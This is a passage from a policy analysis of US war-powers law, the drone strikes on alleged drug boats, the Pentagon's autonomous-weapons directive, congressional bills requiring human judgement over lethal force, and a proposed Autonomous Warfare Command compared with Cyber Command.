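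The official was speaking only of these strikes, but if there are no hostilities unless the enemy can hurt American personnel, a campaign fought with machines from a safe distance never starts the clock, however long it lasts and however many people it kills. The need for crews limits the size of a drone campaign, but autonomous weapons need fewer people for each attack, so a president could use them to fight a large war without ever needing a vote in Congress.

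The constitution might do little to guarantee Congress a vote. In an April 2011 opinion on Libya, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that a president needs Congress's prior approval only for prolonged and substantial engagements, which typically expose American personnel to significant risk. A war fought by machines might not meet that test either.

The inference holds only if the enemy cannot strike back. In the strait example, the launchers on shore could sink a ship of the task group, so a midnight activation would probably count as hostilities even on the administration's reading. A state with missiles can also retaliate against bases far from the machines that attacked it. The exemption would therefore apply most broadly to attacks on weak opponents, such as the crew of a speedboat.

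There is some reason to tie the law to American casualties. Congress passed it after a war that had killed some 58,000 Americans, many of them conscripts, and voters have more at stake when a president risks their lives. But the argument from consent is about killing, so it applies equally when no American is in danger. A campaign without American casualties may need a legal limit even more, because voters are less likely to pay attention when there are no funerals at home.

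FCNL's objections are mainly historical. The House committee that drafted the law replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered "hostilities" somewhat broader. Its report applied the word even to a confrontation in which no shots had been fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. This is awkward for the administration, which justifies killing cartel members by saying that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Its lawyers could reply that the two terms need not match, because "armed conflict" comes from the laws of war and "hostilities" from an American statute, but the drafters compared the terms directly and chose the broader one.

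Congress has since applied the word "hostilities" to acts that put few Americans at risk. In 2019 it passed a resolution that counted refuelling other countries' aircraft over Yemen as hostilities, and in 2020 it passed one that did the same for the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both, so they show Congress's view but are not binding.

FCNL also points out that presidents have reported low-risk attacks under the 1973 law, including President Bill Clinton's strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. This is weaker evidence, because the law also requires a report when forces equipped for combat enter another country's territory, and presidents usually write that they are reporting "consistent with" the law, and so concede very little. Even so, the historical case against the administration is strong. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer,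 calls the administration's argument "incorrect and dangerous" in Just Security's *War Powers*.

### What Congress and the courts have done

Congress has not voted to stop the boat strikes. On 17 December 2025, after two failed attempts in the Senate, the House voted 216 to 210 against a resolution to end them (Congressional Record). The same day it voted 213 to 211 against barring attacks on Venezuela without congressional approval (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The following month American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the House then voted down another resolution on the country (CBS News, *House votes down latest war powers resolution to block Trump*). On the first anniversary of the boat campaign, four senior Democrats introduced a new resolution against it (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce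 War Powers Resolution*, 2026).

The strikes have continued, and one on 30 November 2026 killed six people, bringing the toll to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* gives a slightly higher count, which includes people lost at sea, and reports that the strikes have destroyed at least 81 vessels. Military officials say that no American service member has been harmed, so the official's factual premise has held up, which shows how long a campaign can last under this reading of the law.

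The war with Iran, which Trump began on 28 February 2026, is a useful comparison because it clearly put Americans in danger. On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to withdraw. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that this was the first time both chambers had done so under the 1973 law. Both chambers had also passed the resolutions vetoed in 2019 and 2020, but those, unlike this one, needed the president's signature. Republican senators reversed course a day later, after Trump berated them at a private lunch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026).

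The House passed further resolutions in July and on 15 September, the latter by 220 votes to 204. The Senate rejected the September resolution by 48 votes to 51 on 19 November (Frudd, 2026, *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips*). The administration argues that the 1973 law is unconstitutional and does not bind it. The Pentagon has also said that the operation that began the war ended in May, though CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* notes that the two sides kept exchanging fire for months.

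The White House disputes the validity of the June resolution, and it has a serious argument. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot override the executive by passing a measure that doesn't go to the president to sign or veto. If that applies here, Congress can force a withdrawal only by passing a law, which would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber if the president vetoed it. In September, 424 members of the House voted, so an override would have taken 283 votes, 63 more than the resolution received.

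The definition of "hostilities" therefore matters a great deal, because it determines whether the 60-day limit applies. If it does, a president needs majorities in both chambers to continue a war past 60 days; otherwise, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to stop it. But the war with Iran shows that a president can ignore the limit, since it went on for months past 60 days with Americans plainly at risk. A force of machines would thus give presidents one more way around a law that they can already defy with few consequences.

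Courts have mostly refused to enforce the limit. When ten members of the House sued over Libya in 2011, a federal judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing. The families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadian men killed in a boat strike in October 2025, have a more direct injury, and they sued in Massachusetts in January 2026. They say the men had been fishing and working on farms in Venezuela and were on their way home. CBS News' *Families of 2 men killed in Caribbean boat strike sue U.S. government* reports that the families are seeking compensation under a law on deaths at sea and another that lets foreigners sue over breaches of international law.

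In November 2026, Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first suit by survivors, in Pittsburgh. According to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), they allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March, hours after Ecuador's navy had inspected it and found no contraband. Two of the 17 crew suffered severe burns. Their suit and the Trinidadian families' suit were still pending at the start of December. A court could decide that the Trinidadian families deserve compensation without ruling on whether Congress had to approve the campaign.

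## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and the attempt to write it into law

Congress has struggled to stop wars that presidents want to fight, but it can make rules about weapons years before anyone uses them. It has so far left the rules on autonomous weapons almost entirely to the Pentagon. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter signed in November 2012 and the department revised in January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, which can rewrite it without asking Congress.

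The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control every attack, though news reports often describe it in one of these ways.

### Which weapons need senior approval

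The directive excludes some weapons, including cyber weapons, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. Mines attack whatever sets them off, with no further human decision, but separate rules already governed them.

Other weapons must meet the directive's standards but do not need the senior review. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. The most important exemption is for autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against a sudden or massed attack, as long as a person supervises them and they do not select people as targets.

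That exemption fits Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode. If the directive had existed when engineers were developing Patriot, the battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 would probably not have needed senior approval. The exemption is sensible for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but it gives the less demanding review to the kind of autonomous weapon with the longest record of killing the wrong people.

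In the strait example, munitions that wait for an operator to mark a target are semi-autonomous, so they are exempt from senior approval. Under the 2012 text, the exemption holds only if munitions carried on an uncrewed craft do not start choosing their own targets when they lose their radio link. The munitions that search thirty kilometres of coast for radars and launchers need senior approval.

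The 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged, according to the Pentagon's own announcement, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding new ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added no major new limits and that experts expected it to make the approval process easier to understand. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against such weapons, called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

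### Three signatures, twice

Before formal development begins, three people must approve the weapon. Two are civilians, the under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering. The third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer. Before the forces receive the weapon, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, joined by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Since all three must agree each time, the officer can block a weapon that both civilians want. The president and the defence secretary do not have to approve it.

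In the first round, the officials examine the weapon's design. The 2012 text requires the design to let commanders exercise judgement over the use of force and to keep failures unlikely. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time the commander intended, or else break off or get instructions from an operator. The 2023 version applies the same rule to the area the commander intended. The officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

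In the second round, the reviewers must confirm that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. They must also confirm that trained operators can understand its controls and switch it on and off, and that lawyers have finished their review. If engineers or machine learning later change how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

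For the munitions in the strait, this process could establish how reliably they stay inside a boundary and how often they confuse a launcher with a drilling rig. A commander deciding at midnight has no time to find this out. But the officials in Washington would give their approval years earlier, without knowing which coast the munitions would search or whether a truce might start at three in the morning.

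The deputy defence secretary, another civilian, can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the reviewers had to request the waiver, and nobody could waive the legal review. The waiver is a reasonable way to get a weapon to troops under attack, but it also makes the review easiest to avoid during a war, when a weapon is most likely to go straight into use.

### What "appropriate" judgement requires

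The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that no fixed level of judgement suits every case. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of war and even between functions of the same weapon.

Judgement in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require them to control each attack. A commander who studies the coast, sets the area and hours, and activates eight munitions has exercised judgement, even if nobody looks at a target afterwards. Under the directive, people therefore exercise much of the required judgement when they activate the weapon.

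It does not reserve that decision for a civilian or for any particular rank. Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The Department of Defense text makes combatant commanders responsible for employing each weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval.

These duties restrict activation in that commanders need the senior reviewers' approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it out of an exempt category. Without that approval, a captain could not take a gun exempted for ship defence, mount it on a crewless boat and send it to hunt along a shore. But once the reviewers have approved a munition for hunting radars, the directive lets commanders decide when and where to use it, unless a superior or the rules of engagement restrict them.

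There is a good argument for the flexible standard, because a single rule strict enough to prevent reckless use of a munition that searches a populated coast for six hours would make Phalanx useless. But the reviewers alone decide whether a weapon fails the test, so the standard could become as meaningless as the "positive human control" that officials required of Patriot.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the reviewers have applied the standard, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon, because there is no public list of approvals and refusals. Officials spoke explicitly in 2019 about the use of the review, but when the revised directive came out in 2023 they declined to say whether anyone had used it, according to the military news site SOFREP. The Congressional Research Service notes that by March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had autonomous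 weapons of this kind or was developing them.

### New doctrine and an order to revise

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack, but did not announce it. Bloomberg News obtained the text and reported on it in June, in an article NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

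The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide any.

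"Initiates actions" could mean that software proposes a strike or that it starts one. It might even mean that software launches other weapons. In that case, the last human decision would be to switch on the software that manages the munitions. That decision would come earlier than the last one in the strait, which was to activate a munition, and whoever made it would know even less about what would follow.

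Doctrine provides guidance but does not approve weapons, so the chapter did not change anyone's legal authority. But the 2012 directive makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for joint doctrine on autonomous weapons, so officers were describing a smaller human role before civilian officials had revised their policy. The public could not read the chapter because the latest public edition dates from 2018. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multiyear review, which also produced new guidance on reducing harm to civilians.

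Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine. It is harder to reconcile with the department's own directive, under which a person is "in the loop" only if that person selects the targets. The crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode is "on the loop", because it can stop the gun but is not needed to start it. The official's statement is true only if such weapons do not count as AI, or if firing them is not a critical operational decision.

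On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memorandum's two aims, which are to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The directive had become prominent earlier in the year during the Pentagon's dispute with its AI supplier Anthropic.

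The memorandum does not settle whether the review should become stricter or looser. Hegseth fairly clearly preferred looser. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, he declared that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions needed only an update, although there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

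The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a revised directive. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. If it did revise the directive, four congressional committees should know, because the law requires the department to tell them.

### What the Pentagon must report to Congress

Congress has added to these reporting duties in each of its last three annual defence acts. The act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to explain it. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the department to report each waiver of the directive within 30 days. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified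 annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the department expects it to last.

In Feaver's terms, these duties make Congress more likely to detect a department that misuses its freedom. But Basumallik and colleagues find that the law does not clearly require a new notice when officials extend a waiver beyond the expected period, and that the annual report might omit waivers from earlier years. A temporary exception could then last for years without Congress noticing. They propose requiring an update whenever the department extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date.

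All these notices arrive after the decision. A committee that learned of a waiver 30 days later might find the weapon already in use. It could hold a hearing or cut funds, but the law gives it no power to approve or refuse the waiver.

The 2026 act also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April. The committee's report, due by 31 January 2027, must cover ways to maintain appropriate human decision-making. The deputy defence secretary, who grants waivers under the directive, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who signs approvals, are to chair it. At the end of June, no public material showed whether the department had met the April deadline. The act's separate framework for assessing AI models is mandatory only for systems that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, so it might not apply to the software for a weapon issued to a few crews.

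### The Senate's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going beyond reports. It finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate five days later as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). One section covers policy on autonomous weapons, and another covers human oversight of the use of force.

The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the draft, although much of it came from Democrats. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill by Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, who holds the same position on the defence appropriations subcommittee. It also takes substantial portions from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

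The committee's text would write the 2023 review into law and require that people can supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data. The department would record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Commanders would exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to the bill's text, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

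The committee's text would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed covering target selection in a separate bill. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so its text is not directed against autonomous weapons as such.

The records would give civilians a full log like the one that deters the commander in the strait example from secretly moving the boundary. The repository would help officials notice when a fault seen in one battery is present in all of them. But the committee gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

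The Coons–Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, shows how hard it is to turn the directive into a statute. It would change who signs:

| | Directive, 2012 | Directive, 2023 | Coons–Reed bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for research and engineering |
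| Before the forces receive it | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman | Under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary, but not of the legal review | Deputy secretary | Under secretary for research and engineering, for the updated legal review |

Under the bill, a single civilian would make both decisions, and the officer would lose the power to block a weapon. This would formally tighten civilian control. But the remaining civilian would be the one responsible for technology, and the under secretary for policy, whose job includes considering allies and escalation, would no longer take part. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's version as codifying the existing process, so the committee may have kept all the current reviewers.

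The bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". It sorts weapons into two levels by the risk a malfunction would pose to human life, which is little or none at level 1 and moderate to high at level 2. The definition does not specify what a person must do at either level. A munition that searches for launchers would clearly be at level 2, but the commander could not tell from the definition whether to watch each attack or leave it unsupervised.

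Other parts are more concrete. An approval would last three years, and then the under secretary would have to review the weapon again. This would also apply to weapons that passed the earlier reviews or did not go through them. A variant "substantially similar" to an approved weapon would count as approved, which would save work but could repeat the mistake of reusing Safeguard's logic in Patriot.

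The bill would exempt supervised weapons that defend any site against sudden or massed attacks, and those that protect drones or crewless vessels. The 2012 exemption covered only places and craft with people in them. The bill would also loosen the rules on legal review by letting the under secretary waive an updated review, even for more than a year, if forces were using the weapon in a real conflict.

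The most unusual exemption is for weapons that nobody monitors continuously. The defence secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives, and then notify the congressional defence committees. If any committee objected within 30 days, the exemption would fail. This would give Congress a say over a particular weapon before its use, which no existing reporting duty does.

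A court might strike down that veto. The *Chadha* ruling, which already casts doubt on the Iran resolution, would probably apply even more strongly here, because the objection would come from one committee rather than from a vote of both chambers. Departments often respect such objections anyway, because the same committees decide their budgets.

### The House's version

The House bill would require less. It would give the department a year to update its policy, four times as long as Trump's memorandum allowed. The new policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force by autonomous systems. Of the proposals in Congress, this comes closest to addressing who decides on activation, but the word "existing" leaves authority where it is now, mostly with officers.

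A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, is stricter in one respect. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Tom Barrett, introduced it on 17 July. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

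The "or" in that list matters because a person who approves each strike can prevent a mistake, while someone overseeing eight munitions may be able only to watch as one dives. If oversight alone is enough, the midnight activation would be lawful under the bill as long as someone was monitoring the screens.

### Statute or policy

The main argument for a statute is that it lasts. A deputy secretary signed the directive, and a later one could quickly exempt a whole class of weapons, as long as the committees were notified within 30 days. Changing a statute requires the approval of both chambers and, in practice, the president. A statute also fits the argument from consent, because elected legislators would have debated and voted on the rule. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from October 2026, urges Congress to use the 2027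 defence bill to enact one.

A law that is hard to change is a drawback if the rule is bad. Basumallik and colleagues worry that detailed requirements could prove too rigid or soon go out of date, and suggest preserving some power to waive them. They note that the Senate text does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the review aside in an emergency. Without that power, a battery under attack from a new kind of drone might have to wait for three signatures. But keeping the waiver unchanged would make the law easiest to avoid in an emergency, when it is needed most.

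They also propose letting the rules expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to revisit them. The War Powers Resolution, at least on paper, requires a president to get Congress to act in order to continue a war. An expiring rule on weapons would instead let a president who disliked it wait for it to lapse, or veto its renewal. Congress passes a defence act every year anyway, so it can correct a permanent rule nearly as often as it could renew a temporary one. Setting a fixed date for review, while keeping the rule in force until Congress changes it, would give most of the benefit with less risk.

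How much a statute adds also depends on how easily its requirements can be enforced. The Senate bill would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, it can comply without changing its practices. Courts would rarely correct it, given how reluctant they have been to enforce the limits on war itself. Requirements to keep a log, report a near miss or obtain a named official's signature are easier to enforce, because anyone with access to the files can see whether the Pentagon complied.

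The requirement for a means of intervention is more difficult. The military has a strong reason to want autonomous weapons where an enemy jams communications, but nobody can recall a munition by radio there. A law that requires a working radio link throughout the attack would rule out this use. If the law requires only that the munition's receiver work at launch, it protects nobody once the jamming begins. Congress would have to choose between these readings or leave the choice to the officials it is trying to restrain. An automatic time limit would help in either case, but it would be set beforehand and could not take account of a later truce.

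A statute therefore seems the better place for rules about who approves a weapon, what records its users keep and what Congress is told. Technical standards fit better in policy because they will change as engineers learn how these weapons fail. Neither the directive nor the main proposals would require a civilian to authorise a weapon's activation. A president or defence secretary who wanted that requirement could impose it through the rules of engagement without waiting for Congress.

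### The bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version by 18 votes to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the floor on 14 July got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Senate had not taken it up again by mid-November. Staff from the two armed services committees have been working on a compromise since September.

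Issues other than autonomous weapons are holding up the bill. The hardest are the size of the defence budget and the war with Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), which expected no floor vote before December. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine told reporters the bill had become tied to defence spending talks. In early December the committees had still not published an agreed text, and support for a new robotics command that the Senate bill would create looked doubtful. Both versions expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

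Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, with at least 255 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, which changed who would write the next bill. Reed, one of the two senators whose bill supplied most of the autonomy language, is in line to chair the Senate committee and could lead the drafting. Coons may leave the defence appropriations subcommittee to chair the Foreign Relations Committee. In the House, the likely chair is Adam Smith, who has promised more public testimony from Pentagon officials and a revived subcommittee for investigations. The current Republican chair, Mike Rogers, will not seek to remain his party's leader on the committee.

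Democrats may therefore prefer to wait for January, although they would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 senators required to end debate and the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a veto. Smith has already expressed doubt that Trump would sign a compromise this year. But Congress overrode Trump's veto of the 2021 defence act, and in June Republicans on the Senate committee accepted the rules on autonomous weapons even though they still had the majority to remove them.

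## A separate command for autonomous forces and the precedent of Cyber Command

While Congress argued over the defence bill, Pete Hegseth began planning a headquarters for autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral. The United States has eleven combatant commands with different roles. Special Operations Command mainly trains and equips commandos, who then normally operate under a regional commander. Cyber Command trains its own forces and also directs many of their operations. If the new command resembles Cyber Command, its commander could order autonomous weapons to be switched on, but if it resembles Special Operations Command, it will have little direct say over when that happens.

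### Project Agincourt

A small team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Hegseth appointed Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, to lead it. Under their method, which Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", troops, engineers and companies are to develop systems together and try them out in exercises and, when possible, in combat (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). For autonomous weapons, this is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own directive, which requires realistic testing before the forces receive the weapon.

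On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior officials and commanders a one-page memorandum of deadlines. Vincent (2026) published it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team is to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and send President Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027.

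Hegseth has argued that a civilian office would not be enough. Civilian leaders can supply direction and urgency, he said in remarks quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, but "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures". He has a point, since a four-star headquarters usually outlasts the secretary who creates it. But that is also a reason for later civilians to worry, because a secretary who wanted fewer autonomous weapons would have to overrule the officers who knew most about them. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, predicts that such a command would act as a "sales team" for robotic systems.

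### What needs Congress

News reports differ on whether Trump can create the command by himself. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish one under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The second account fits the statute better, but the command Hegseth described would also have "service-like authorities" over money, people and equipment, and some of these may require a new law.

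| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Establish the headquarters | The president, who must then notify Congress |
| Appoint a four-star commander | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Give the command its own budget and buying powers, like those of Special Operations Command | Probably Congress, by legislation |
| Pay for it | Congress |
| Assign it forces and let it direct operations | The president and the defence secretary |

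The Senate will have a Democratic majority by the time it receives a nomination. Before confirming a commander, senators could ask who will activate the weapons and seek a promise to be told if that changes. Funding is another obstacle. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds were to come from a separate budget bill whose passage was in doubt. According to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has since said that the $350 billion version "is not going to happen", though he thought about $100 billion might pass.

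If Congress does not legislate, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A secretary can delegate only powers the office already has, so Hegseth could let the new commander set priorities for the services and coordinate their purchases, but could not create a separate budget line. The quoted sentence accompanies a plan to consult Congress on acquisition and service-like powers, so it probably concerns buying and training, not attacks.

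Secretary Hegseth already has authority over operations, so with the president's approval he could assign forces to the new commander and let that officer direct attacks without a new statute. Even if Congress refused every power the Pentagon has requested, he could still decide whether the command supplies weapons or uses them. To make that decision itself, Congress would have to write a restriction into law.

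### Supplying the weapons or directing them

Most of the mission the Pentagon has approved concerns supply. The command is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It is also to "deliver persistent combat power", which could mean giving weapons to other commanders or using them in combat itself. Nothing published so far gives it authority over particular attacks.

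The Senate committee's proposal is similar. Section 917 of its defence bill would permit, but not require, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to test systems. Congressional officials said that Ukraine's and Russia's separate forces for uncrewed systems had influenced the idea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. One official said the problem was how to generate such forces and deliver them coherently to combatant commanders, which would make the new command a supplier of forces.

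The bill's wording is less clear. It would give the commander authority over all functions relating to these systems, including "operational employment through other combatant commands". The word "through" suggests that a regional commander would still direct the fighting. But the phrase could also let the robotics commander decide how other headquarters use the systems, which would create the two masters General Nichols warned about in the dispute over atomic bombs.

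The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) quotes this clause as a reason to drop the section. It draws on David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, who fears the change would separate autonomous systems from the commanders responsible for winning the battle. Deptula also argues that forces should be organised around objectives, not types of hardware. The association has an interest in the outcome because it represents supporters of the Air Force, which could lose control of some of its drones. Still, the objection is strong if the new command directs attacks, though much weaker if it only supplies trained units, as Special Operations Command has done for decades.

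The task group's commander in the strait would still decide whether to activate the eight munitions at midnight if the new headquarters had only trained the crews and delivered the weapons. If the headquarters directed their use, the order might instead come from an officer in the United States who knew the software well but not the fishing boats.

In April 2026 one regional commander, General Francis Donovan, ordered the creation of the similarly named Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Donovan heads Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America and the Caribbean. The new unit will "employ" autonomous and semi-autonomous systems (Seapower, *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*). If other regions copy this arrangement, regional commanders and their subordinates will probably keep control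 over activating these systems.

A supplier that prepares the munition's target library, default settings and training course can still determine much of what those officers can choose. Patriot crews in 2003, for example, had inherited broad criteria for classifying missiles as hostile and a habit of trusting those criteria. Under the Senate's proposal, a command created to spread autonomous systems quickly would also help test them, which would give it a reason to be lenient. The civilians who sign approvals would therefore need test results from outside the command.

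### How Cyber Command gained its freedom

Cyber Command began in 2010 as part of Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces, and became a full combatant command in May 2018. Until then it had needed high-level approval for most attacks on foreign computers. A secret directive that Obama signed in 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked a year later, required the president to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation. Other departments also reviewed proposals, and officers complained that this took too long.

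In August 2018 Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Its text is classified, but in 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, described it as allowing the president to delegate defined powers to the defence secretary for time-sensitive cyber operations. The secretary could pass those powers on to Cyber Command. Press reports in 2018 said the new authority covered operations below the level of a use of force, which were unlikely to kill anyone or do serious damage.

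The command soon used it. During the congressional elections that November, the command reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread political disinformation. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, told senators in 2021 that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election.

President Biden reviewed the policy and, according to press reports in 2022, left the Pentagon most of its freedom. The changes reportedly gave the White House a clearer view of cyber operations and gave the State Department more say over those that affected computers in third countries. After Trump returned in 2025, senior officials called for more offensive operations, and there is no public sign that the White House has taken back the power to approve them. Authority over drone strikes moved between the White House and commanders as presidents changed, but the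 Pentagon kept most of its authority over cyber operations when the presidency changed parties.

The limit on damage may help explain why. A failed cyber operation within that limit might expose a secret technique or anger an ally, but it seldom kills anyone. The same limit would rule out nearly every attack a loitering munition could make. The cyber precedent therefore supports delegating the use of autonomous jammers or decoys fairly well, but it offers much less support for delegating lethal searches along a coast.

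Cyber Command's history suggests how a command for autonomous forces might behave. Cyber Command was given more authority over its operations three months after its promotion. The promotion may not have caused this, since Trump and his advisers already wanted a more aggressive policy, but a four-star commander with trained forces and a list of missed opportunities is well placed to ask for more authority. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer quoted by Common Dreams, expects the Senate's robotics command to face the same incentives to expand its mission as its predecessors. It could likewise start by supplying other commands and later seek to direct operations itself.

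### What Congress asked to be told

Congress helped to loosen the old rules in its defence act of August 2018, which classed clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activity". This exempted them from the procedure for covert action, in which the president must sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees.

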